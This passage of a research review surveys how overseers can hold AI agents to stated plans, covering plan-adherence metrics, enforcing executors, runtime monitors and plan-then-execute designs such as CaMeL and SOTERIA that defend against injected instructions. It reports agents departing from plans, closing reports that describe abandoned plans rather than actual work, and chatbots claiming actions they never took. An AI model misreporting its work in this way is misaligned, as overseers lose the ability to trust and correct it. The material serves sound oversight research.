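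Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, monitor the agent's own actions. They note that Fritz and McIlraith were concerned with outside events. In Pereira et al.'s setting, one agent has promised another to achieve something, such as delivering a package, and the other watches its actions. After each action, their method estimates whether the agent has moved closer to the goal. A truck that drives away from its destination, for example, has taken an unhelpful step. The method allows a set number of these steps, since the agent may have other errands, and concludes that the agent has abandoned the commitment if it exceeds that number. In simulations, the method detected nearly all abandoned commitments.

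The method tests whether the agent is still pursuing its goal, so an agent that reached the goal quickly by forbidden means would pass. It also requires the observer to see every action and know the goal.

One of its ingredients, the landmark, is useful for writing plans. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. For example, if a package has to fly to another city, it must at some point be on a plane. Because every successful run reaches the landmark, a clause that requires it gives the overseer an intermediate point to check without lowering the plan's fitness (the share of acceptable runs that the plan permits). If the goal is a passing suite that includes the new test, the existence of that test is a landmark. A change to line 212 is a landmark only if no other change would fix the fault.

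### The need for a model of actions

All these systems rely on a model of what actions do, and language-model agents often lack one. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, point out that the tool descriptions agents receive usually explain how to call a tool, but not when a call is appropriate or what it changes. They had language models infer the preconditions and effects of 100 invented tools from documentation and records of use. When the best of these inferred descriptions were used to limit an agent's choice of tools, it completed 98% of its tasks, compared with 99% using descriptions known to be correct.

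This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers supplied a fixed vocabulary for describing the state of a task, and most of the records came from successful runs, which show a tool's effects better than its preconditions. Real agents also use tools that are much harder to describe, such as a command line, which can delete a file, start a server or send an email, depending on what the agent types.

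The agent's own predictions may not fill the gap. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites studies in which language models made substantial errors when tracking preconditions and the effects of actions. Some of that evidence is old, and current models probably do better.

In debugging, though, even a very good model of the tools would leave out the most important fact, whether a particular edit fixes the bug, and the agent has to find that out. A planner for delivery trucks can assume that driving to a town gets the truck there. The regression for the date bug similarly assumed that editing the date module makes the date code correct, which isn't true of every edit. A clause about the order of actions, such as "write a failing test before any edit", avoids this problem because a monitor can check it from the log without predicting what any action will do.

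A monitor can check a clause about a result by testing for the expected effect after the action. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that pairs its actions with short functions to check whether the expected effect occurred, and makes a new plan if an action fails. Someone has to write those functions, but for the edit to the date module, the agent's new test can do much of the checking.

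## Do language-model agents carry out the plans they state?

Two 2026 studies measured how well agents keep to plans. Liu and colleagues gave coding agents a ready-made plan, so their study tests how well agents follow instructions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues had agents write the plans themselves, so their study tests whether agents do what they said they would.

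### Scoring a run against a four-phase plan

Liu and colleagues' standard plan consisted of the four phases listed earlier, here called navigation (N), reproduction (R), patching (P) and validation (V). Their software turns each trace into a sequence of phases and gives separate labels to work outside the plan. Let Φ be the set of m phases in the plan and S the set of phases in the trace. Three scores compare them:

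- coverage = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that appear at least once;
- order = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m, where iₖ is the step at which the k-th planned phase first appears, and LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence;
- fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|, which falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention.

The overall score is the geometric mean of coverage, order and fidelity. These scores compare a plan with a single trace, whereas fitness and precision compare it with a set of traces.

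In one of the paper's examples, the plan was to navigate, reproduce the bug, patch and validate. The agent started these phases at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10, respectively. The longest increasing subsequence of those step numbers has length 3 (for example, 1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4. Coverage is 1 because all four phases appear.

In another run, the agent navigated, patched and submitted. Its coverage and order scores are both 2/4. Skipping a phase lowers both scores, since a phase that never appears can't be part of the sequence.

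The order score doesn't account for repeated phases. An agent that validates its patch, edits the code again and submits the result untested still gets a full score. An overseer who wants to prevent this needs a separate clause in the plan, such as "run the tests after the last edit".

Given the labellers' near-perfect agreement on phases (the kappa of 0.99 mentioned earlier), an overseer can check a plan this coarse with confidence.

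### How closely the agents followed it

The study covers 21,120 runs with four models and eight versions of the plan. Most of the runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. The table shows the results for the standard plan.

| Model | Issues solved | Overall score, solved issues | Overall score, unsolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
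| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Devstral-small almost always went through the four phases in order, but its fidelity was only about 0.80, the score for adding one kind of work to a four-phase plan. The added work was often a run of the project's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider good practice. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases.

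For three of the models, successful runs followed the plan more closely than failed ones. The difference was statistically significant for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), but not for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.285).

Liu and colleagues explain GPT-5 mini's result by the difficulty of the issues. When an issue looked easy, the model often skipped the reproduction test and went straight to the patch. It followed the plan more closely on harder issues, which it was also more likely to fail. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because failed runs followed the plan more closely than successful ones even among the easy issues (0.81 against 0.75). Among the hardest issues, successful runs followed it more closely (0.83 against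 0.68). An overseer who treated every skipped phase as a warning sign would therefore have flagged many of GPT-5 mini's good runs.

### Plan or habit?

An agent with a high score might have behaved the same way without the plan, so Liu and colleagues tested the models with the plan removed. Devstral-small still went through most of the same phases in the same order, while the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched. All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose default behaviour already resembled the plan, and largest for DeepSeek-R1.

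Changing the plan's order gives a clearer test. One version put the patch before the reproduction test. Devstral-small mostly kept writing the test first, and its order score in successful runs fell from 0.99 to 0.75, so its near-perfect adherence to the standard plan was largely habit. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch. It solved 196 issues instead of 191, but the gain disappeared among issues with stable outcomes across repeated runs.

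Leaving a phase out of the plan had a similar effect. When the plan no longer mentioned reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway, though less consistently than with no plan. The DeepSeek models dropped it. All four models solved fewer issues than with the standard plan. Removing validation from the plan hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it relied on that phase to catch wrong patches, but made little difference to DeepSeek-V3.

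Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Part of their evidence is weak because DeepSeek-R1 often failed for an unrelated reason. When the reproduction step was removed from the plan, the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 issues, and the harness eventually ended those runs.

Adding phases to the plan rarely helped. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran the existing tests at the start and end already, and they solved about as many issues when the plan required this. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer, perhaps because the long test output early in the run distracted it from finding the bug. Adding a step to summarize the changes before submitting made little difference, except to DeepSeek-R1, which again produced malformed tool calls.

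Even the standard plan could prevent an agent from solving an issue. Each model solved between 11 and 34 issues without the plan that it had failed with it, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers accounted for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a reproduction test that was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to pass it. The clause "write a failing test before any edit" carries the same risk.

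An agent may depart from its plan because it loses track of it as its context fills up. Liu and colleagues tested this by repeating the plan every five steps, and report fewer violations and more solved issues. But the scores in successful runs barely moved. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.83 to 0.85, GPT-5 mini's stayed at 0.75, and DeepSeek-R1's fell. This suggests that forgetting isn't the main cause of departures.

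Adherence also fell by 13% on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose issues the models are less likely to have seen in training. Agents gave up early on reproduction tests and often validated their patches with existing tests instead of new ones. The figure is rough because the comparison used only the 31 issues that at least one model could solve, but it suggests that results on familiar tasks may overstate how well an agent will follow a plan on a new one.

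*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 2,053 instructions from the files that developers write to guide coding agents. Across the relevant commits (saved sets of code changes), agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the remaining 8.3%. This pattern also looks like habit, and it remained after the researchers excluded instructions with few relevant commits. If agents treat plan clauses the same way, an agent that ignores a clause once will probably ignore it again, and an overseer can find the ignored clauses in a few trial runs.

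### Plans that agents wrote themselves

Oota and colleagues had three models plan and carry out tasks from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), Mind2Web and WebArena (web tasks), and SWE-bench Verified. In the basic setup, the model wrote a plan, and an ordinary agent loop then ran with the plan in its prompt but nothing forcing the agent to follow it.

A program then tried to match each checkable step of the plan to an action in the trace. It counted the plan as kept only if it could match every such step in the stated order, with extra actions allowed in between. The table shows the percentage of plans kept, overall and by the number of steps in the plan.

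| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 3 or fewer | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
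| | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

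The paper's abstract says agents kept 22–45% of their plans on three of the benchmarks, but this range leaves out Gemma 4's 12.1% on SWE-bench. WebArena was the exception, with 42–68% of plans kept. Some of the results for long plans are based on very few cases.

People found it hard to decide whether an agent had kept a plan of this kind. Two annotators read the same 100 household runs and gave the same verdict on 71 of them, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.35. The program's kappa with each annotator was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

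One published trace shows how it can be unclear whether an agent followed its plan. The plan was to take a pillow to the sofa, then find a second pillow and take it there too. The agent tried to pick up both pillows at the armchair, then carried them over one at a time. Under the program's rule, the early attempt can count as an extra action. A stricter reader might say the agent started on the second pillow too soon.

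Liu and colleagues found near-perfect agreement on which phase a single action belongs to. Oota and colleagues' annotators had the harder task of judging a whole run against a free-form plan. An overseer can probably make such judgments more reliable by asking about one clause of the plan at a time and stating in advance what counts as fulfilling it.

### Why longer plans fail more often

On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 kept about 85% of its shortest plans but only about 25% of those with more than ten steps. Several other things change with a plan's length, so this drop doesn't by itself show that detail makes agents deviate.

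The simplest explanation is that a longer plan has more steps to miss, and Oota and colleagues count a plan as broken if the agent misses any checkable step. Suppose the shortest plans, 84.5% of which survived, had three steps each. Each step then had a 94.5% chance of being kept, and at that rate a twelve-step plan would survive 51% of the time. The observed figure was 25%, but it varied widely between repetitions, so a constant risk per step could explain much of the fall.

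On the household tasks, a constant risk of failure at each step explains far less. Gemma 4 kept 91.7% of its shortest plans. If those had three steps, it should have kept 82% of its seven-step plans, but it kept under 5% of plans with six or seven steps. The individual steps in the longer plans must have been harder to keep, or harder for the program to match.

One likely reason is that longer plans were for harder tasks. In the benchmark's demonstrations, examining an object under a lamp takes 3.8 steps on average, while finding two objects and putting them away takes 8.7. The agents also had at most 24 actions per task, so they were more likely to run out of actions on a long plan.

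On the household tasks, Gemma 4 kept 49.4% of its step-by-step plans, which averaged 4.3 steps, but only 0.8% of its hierarchical plans, which break the task into subgoals and averaged 10 steps. Because the model chose the kind of plan for each task, these figures can't separate the effect of plan length from that of structure or task difficulty.

Detail itself may still do some harm, because a longer plan has more room for invented steps, like the missing clearance filter in Aghzal and colleagues' web tasks. To isolate this effect, researchers would have to give the same agent short and long versions of one plan for the same task and compare how often it breaks each clause.

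### Enforcing the plan's structure

Oota and colleagues also built four executors, programs that control which part of the plan the model works on next:

- The fixed executor goes through the original plan in order and never changes it.
- The revisable executor carries out one step at a time and can rewrite the remaining steps after each result.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
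- The search executor tries up to four competing plans from a fresh start and has a model pick the best run.

Every executor ran on every task. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved with the basic setup, where the plan was only in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Model | Plan in prompt | Fixed | Revisable | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
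| | Qwen3.6 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| | Gemma 4 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| | Gemma 4 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| | Gemma 4 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
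| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| | Gemma 4 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

Putting a plan in the prompt, by itself, changed the success rate by less than five percentage points in either direction compared with agents that wrote no plan. The best executor outperformed the plan in the prompt in every comparison, and DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48.0% to 91.8%.

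Enforcement accounts for only part of these gains. The search executor gets several attempts at each task, and the hierarchical one calls the model more often. To control for the extra attempts, the researchers ran the planless agent three times and had the same kind of judge pick the best run. DeepSeek-V4 then solved 52.6% of the household tasks, far below 91.8%. But on SWE-bench, three planless attempts did slightly better than search.

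The fixed executor shows the effect of enforcement more clearly, because it makes one attempt with one plan. It solved more tasks than putting the plan in the prompt did in nine of the twelve rows, tied in one and solved fewer in two, both on WebArena. Gemma 4 gained the most. Holding an agent to its plan therefore need not reduce performance much, although DeepSeek-V4 lost ten points on WebArena.

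Revisable plans did better than fixed plans in seven rows and worse in five. Revision helped all three models on the household tasks, and it helped DeepSeek-V4 on every benchmark. On SWE-bench, the other two models did clearly better when they could not change the plan. The models may differ because weaker ones revise badly, but three models are too few to tell.

These executors guarantee that the agent takes the steps in order, but it may not finish them. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans on SWE-bench averaged 13.7 steps, of which it completed an average of 2.0. In a single set of runs, it finished the whole plan on only 0.5% of the issues, yet hierarchical planning solved more issues than any other method. The agent must therefore have solved many issues without finishing the plan.

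The revisable executor, by contrast, completed 100% of its steps on both the household and the coding tasks. But it could rewrite steps before they counted as failures, so an overseer can't tell from a perfect score against the latest plan how much of the original plan remained.

An overseer can also enforce a clause by removing the means to break it. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions about how to do a task. Models agreed to the instructions, but they followed some 97% of the time and only 0–4% of the time followed others, including those on reading files and masking private data. When Shin took away the tools that let the model delegate the work, compliance rose from 0% to 75%.

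### Do departures matter in practice?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far agents departed from their plans in real developers' sessions. They sorted planned and executed steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Their divergence score is 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|, where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in the same order in both the plan P and the log L, and |P| is the number of planned steps. The score is 0 if the log contains all the planned step types in order and 1 if it contains none of them. The mean across 2,646 sessions was 0.357.

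This score had no detectable relationship with whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Most departures may well have been harmless. But with only six types, the score counts planned and unplanned edits alike as writing, so it can't detect an edit to the wrong file, which is often the kind of departure an overseer most wants to catch.

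An overseer may also not know which plan to hold the agent to. In 535 sessions, the agent kept a formal task list and also described its plans in ordinary text. The two matched poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match. The task list usually came early and followed the user's request, while the plans in ordinary text came later and covered the next few changes to the code. An overseer should therefore name one document as the commitment before the run starts.

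An agent's closing report is least helpful when the agent has departed from its plan. When agents followed their plans exactly, the order of work in the report was typically closer to the log than to the plan. In the sessions that diverged most, it was closer to the abandoned plan than to the log. The researchers don't claim that the agents intended to mislead anyone, but a developer who reads only the report could easily think the agent had followed its plan.

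*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, counted 763 cases (11.5% of reports) in which an agent strayed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. Only 35 reports (0.5%) described an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. Users therefore seem to complain much less often about rigid adherence than about unwanted improvisation. The true ratio between the two failures is probably less extreme, because users may notice a broken agreement more easily than a missed chance to adapt.

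### Promises the agent cannot keep

A clause can be precise and easy to check but useless if the agent has no way to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. In the notation used earlier, a plan with such a clause has an empty L(p), because no trace the agent could produce would satisfy it.

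One study tested four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests, for example to set a reminder, watch a software build or remember an allergy. With no tools and no information about their own limits, the models failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%.

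The automatic checker somewhat overreported failures. After correcting for this, Tang and colleagues estimated a failure rate of at least 31.5%. They also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these requests produced more failures than commands that people had given to voice assistants. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its responses, usually avoiding failure by explaining what it couldn't do. However, the same model also judged the responses.

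Giving the models a scheduling tool reduced the failure rate to 14.8%, but it created another way to fail. In 7.6% of the promises that needed a call to the tool, the model never made the call, excluding replies in which it mainly asked the user for details.

The researchers tried three remedies. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each changed the failure rate and how much more often the model refused a request it could have carried out.

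| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Wrong refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model its limits | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it when to use a tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking the replies worked best, but it only removed bad promises. It didn't make the model call the scheduler.

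An overseer can look for promises the agent can't keep by comparing each clause of the plan with the agent's tools before the run. The agent can't keep "Report back when the nightly build finishes" if nothing will restart the agent after the build. If the agent works overnight with nobody there to answer, it can keep "Ask before changing a public function" only by leaving public functions alone, so in practice the clause becomes a ban.

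## Can a plan bind in outline while its details stay open?

ReCode, described earlier, starts with a plan too empty to check and fills in the steps during the run. A fully detailed plan has plenty to check, but many of its clauses rest on guesses. An agent could instead commit at the start to what the overseer cares about, and decide the rest once it has seen the files, the error message or the web page. Software engineers have long written specifications this way, and several recent agent systems apply the same idea.

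### Refinement and over-specification

A specification can state what a program must do and leave open how. "Return the entries in order of date" permits any sorting method, and if two entries share a date, either may come first. Suppose a programmer writes a more concrete version in which entries with the same date keep their original order. This is a refinement, because it permits nothing that the abstract version forbids. For plans, q refines p if

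L(q) ⊆ L(p)

where L(p) is again the set of traces that plan p permits. This is the same relation as implication between plans, used here as a rule for adding detail.

An agent that follows q cannot break p. Because a refinement of a refinement still refines the original, the agent can add detail in stages, and the overseer only has to compare each version with the one before. If the outline is the middle plan for the date-parsing bug, the agent might read the code and then add that it will change only the function that reads the month, which refines the outline. Adding a step to download a list of month names would not refine it, because the outline forbids network access.

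The definition has a loophole, since permitting less always counts as refining. A plan to do nothing refines any outline made only of prohibitions. A plan that no agent could carry out has an empty L(q), so it refines every outline. The outline should therefore require some result, and the overseer also needs to know that the agent can carry out the refined plan.

Xiao and colleagues use a version of this test that takes the agent's surroundings into account. Their contracts pair an assumption A about the environment with a guarantee G from the agent, and the agent satisfies the contract if all its possible traces lie in

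G ∪ Ā

where Ā is the set of traces in which the assumption fails. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization data and guarantees that the agent refunds only up to the authorized limit. If the service supplies bad data, a wrong refund doesn't count as a breach by the agent. The clause "run the full test suite before finishing" could similarly assume that the test environment works. But a failed assumption releases the agent from the guarantee altogether, so an overseer should attach assumptions sparingly. There is no reason for "use no network" to lapse when the test environment breaks.

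Leaving details open avoids over-specification, which Bertrand Meyer's *On Formalism in Specifications* (1985) lists among the "seven sins of the specifier" and describes as including features of a possible solution that are not features of the problem. A specification that demands one particular sorting method rules out faster ones without improving the result. "Change line 212" over-specifies the date fix in the same way.

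Whether a detail is excessive depends on what the overseer cares about. The clause "use no network" also restricts how the agent works, but the overseer may want to keep the agent away from outside systems even if network access wouldn't change the fix. A simple test for any clause is whether the overseer would object if the agent got the same result without following it.

### Rules instead of steps

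DECLARE, a language that Maja Pesic and Wil van der Aalst developed for business processes, describes a process without listing its steps. A DECLARE model is a set of rules about events, and it permits every trace that satisfies them all. The rules come from templates such as these:

- existence(a): a happens at least once;
- absence(a): a never happens;
- precedence(a, b): b happens only after a has happened;
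- response(a, b): whenever a happens, b happens at some later point.

The middle plan for the date bug fits these templates well if "edit" means a change to the application's code and "ask" means getting approval.

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Edit only the date module | absence(edit outside the date module) |
| Write a failing test before any edit | precedence(failing test, edit) |
| Run the full test suite before finishing | precedence(full suite, finish) |
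| Use no network | absence(network call) |
| Ask before changing a public function | precedence(approval, edit to a public function) |

Writing the clauses this way exposes two gaps. An agent could run the suite at the start, edit the code and finish, and still satisfy the third rule. Adding response(edit, full suite) closes this gap by requiring a suite run after the last edit. The second gap is that the fifth rule lets a single approval cover every later change to a public function. DECLARE's stricter alternate precedence template would require a new approval for each change.

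Here are two traces to check against the five rules plus the added response rule:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the error message | Run the full suite |
| 2 | Write a test, which fails | Write a test, which fails |
| 3 | Edit a private function in the date module | Edit a public function in the date module |
| 4 | Run the full suite, which fails | Finish |
| 5 | Edit the same function again | |
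| 6 | Run the full suite, which passes | |
| 7 | Finish | |

Trace A satisfies all six rules. Each edit obliges the agent to run the suite, which it does at steps 4 and 6. Trace B breaks the approval rule at step 3, and a monitor could block that edit. It also breaks the response rule, but this is certain only at step 4, when the agent finishes without testing its edit. If the harness treats finishing as an action, the monitor can also stop the agent from finishing until it has run the suite.

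These rules leave most of the work open, since the agent may read any file, write as many tests as it likes and try any change inside the module. They can still exclude many traces. In the small example with four kinds of action and five steps, "no network" and "a test before any edit" permit 122 of the 1,024 traces. Adding "a test after every edit" leaves 64, a restriction of 4 bits in total, although the plan doesn't fix the action at any step.

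### Fixing the program and leaving the tools open

Agent designers have turned to outlines largely for security. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes plan-then-execute, a pattern in which the agent plans before it acts. Instructions hidden in a web page or email are then much less likely to redirect the agent, because it chose its steps before reading them.

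ACE (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) is a system of this kind for assistants that use apps from outside developers. The first model receives only the user's request and, optionally, some trusted background, with no list of the apps the user has installed. It invents the tools that the task seems to need, giving each a name, a description, and input and output types, and writes a short program that uses them. For a request to summarize a file, the program calls an invented DocumentLoader, passes the text to an invented TextSummarizer and displays the result.

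The next stage maps each invented tool to one installed app. Software discards apps whose descriptions are too different from the tool's, and a model then judges each remaining pair separately, so one app's description can't affect whether the system accepts another. Before anything runs, ACE also checks where data would go. For example, it rejects a version of the program that would pass bank details to an email app cleared only for personal information. Each app then runs in its own isolated container and receives only the data it needs.

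ACE commits the agent to the order of the steps and the path of the data, but leaves open which app carries out each step. It checks data flows before the run, and during the run it checks that each app returns the right type of output.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on a suite of tool-use tasks from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, ACE reached the correct final result in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of task. With GPT-4o and o3-mini together, it scored only 66.7% on the hardest type, questions about a small database. The results include no scores for the same models without ACE, so we can't tell from them how much the fixed program reduces accuracy.

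These results do illustrate over-specification. The benchmark also compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence. With GPT-4o, ACE answered 81.0% of the database questions correctly but matched the reference sequence on only 66.7%. It therefore reached the right answer with a different sequence of calls on at least one question in seven. An overseer who required the reference sequence would have counted those runs as failures.

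### Fixing every branch in advance

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, commits to more than ACE does. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe CaMeL in *CaMeLoT*, a paper about a successor. One model reads the user's request and writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that names the actual tools. A separate model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content and returns values from them. To tell Bob about a meeting, for example, the program might read a channel's messages, have the second model extract Bob's address from them, and write to him there.

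The plan fixes everything except the values, including which branch the program takes under each condition. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels before each tool call.

CaMeL agents complete fewer tasks than ordinary agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent passes work to several specialists. Using CaMeL for every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the additional failures occurred because the program had to be complete before anyone had seen the data. If a result shows that the task needs another action, an ordinary agent can take it, but a CaMeL agent can do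 so only if its program already has a branch for it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also identifies tasks whose next step depends on retrieved data as particularly hard to do securely. Its agent, Prudentia, can ask a person for approval, and on those tasks it needed far fewer human interventions than two other designs. Debugging consists almost entirely of such steps, because each error message affects what the agent should do next.

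A planner can add branches, but the program grows quickly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner writes the whole program before seeing the screen. At each branch point, a model checks a condition the planner predicted, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the program takes the matching branch.

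| Average per program | CaMeL, ordinary tools | CaMeL, computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in the computer-use programs were fallbacks that didn't run. Ginsberg expected universal plans to grow in this way, although these programs cover only the contingencies the planner thinks likely. Frontier models kept at most 57% of their performance when they worked within the adapted system. A later system, COBRA, completed 41.9% of the 86 tasks that two benchmarks share, compared with 25.6% for Foerster and colleagues' system, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026).

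A complete program does help the overseer, because software can check every path through it before the agent acts. CaMeLoT does this by turning the program into a finite-state model and checking it against rules much like DECLARE's, including precedence and response. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, which the language model can use to repair the program.

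Such a checker can refute a clause with no deadline, such as "eventually resolve or escalate the ticket", by finding a path through the program that ends with the ticket open. A monitor can't do this partway through a run. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, with one faulty plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven faults, while a simplified CaMeL caught only one. This was expected, since they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express.

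Checking early didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. On 97 ordinary tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 and CaMeLoT 51. Both systems blocked another 17 because the program broke a security rule, even though nobody was attacking the agent. CaMeLoT could fully check in advance 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for tools that change something. The other six depended at least partly on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

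### Leaving supporting steps open

A plan can also fix the results and let the agent add whatever steps it needs to reach them. The CGAP system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) does this. In the paper's example, a user wants weather forecasts for Paris and Nice next Monday, and for Nice the day after. A planning program works out that a forecast needs coordinates and a date, and produces a plan with one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts.

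The plan records only that coordinates must be available, not which city they belong to. During execution, the coordinates for Nice are missing, so a language model proposes another lookup. It later proposes a second date lookup, which brings the five planned actions to seven calls. Before accepting an addition, CGAP checks that it helps prepare a later step and that the rest of the plan still works. The model can add up to four supporting actions at a time, but it can't add, drop or reorder the forecasts.

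Each input to a call must also come from a source that the model cites, such as the user's message or an earlier result. Across three models and four benchmarks, CGAP outperformed an ordinary tool-using agent in all 15 comparisons, by up to 28.9 points. Scores fell by up to 16.8 points when a language model, rather than the planning program, wrote the plan.

For the date bug, the plan might require a new test that fails before the fix and passes after it, and a run of the full test suite at the end. The agent could still read as many files as it needed along the way.

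### Checking each call as well as the plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) treats the plan as guidance and makes the rules binding. A language model turns a company's written policies into formal rules, which a person then corrects. One airline rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that the passenger hasn't already taken any of the flights. The formal version requires an earlier check of the same reservation that found no flights taken, whereas a plain precedence rule would accept an earlier check of someone else's reservation.

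The agent then writes a plan with states and branches. A program verifies that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. If a check fails, the planner can retry up to eight times, and if none passes, Soteria proceeds with the best partly verified plan. During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps as a list but may depart from them. A monitor checks each proposed tool call against the rules and blocks any that would break one.

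Soteria also uses refinement to keep verification manageable. Standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation, are sub-plans with a stated result. When the verifier checks the larger plan, it relies on the result rather than the steps inside. With a library of sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

The researchers added the parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the number of rule violations and the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

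| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4 mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Clean successes, GPT-5.4 mini | Clean successes, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| The same, with every call checked | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

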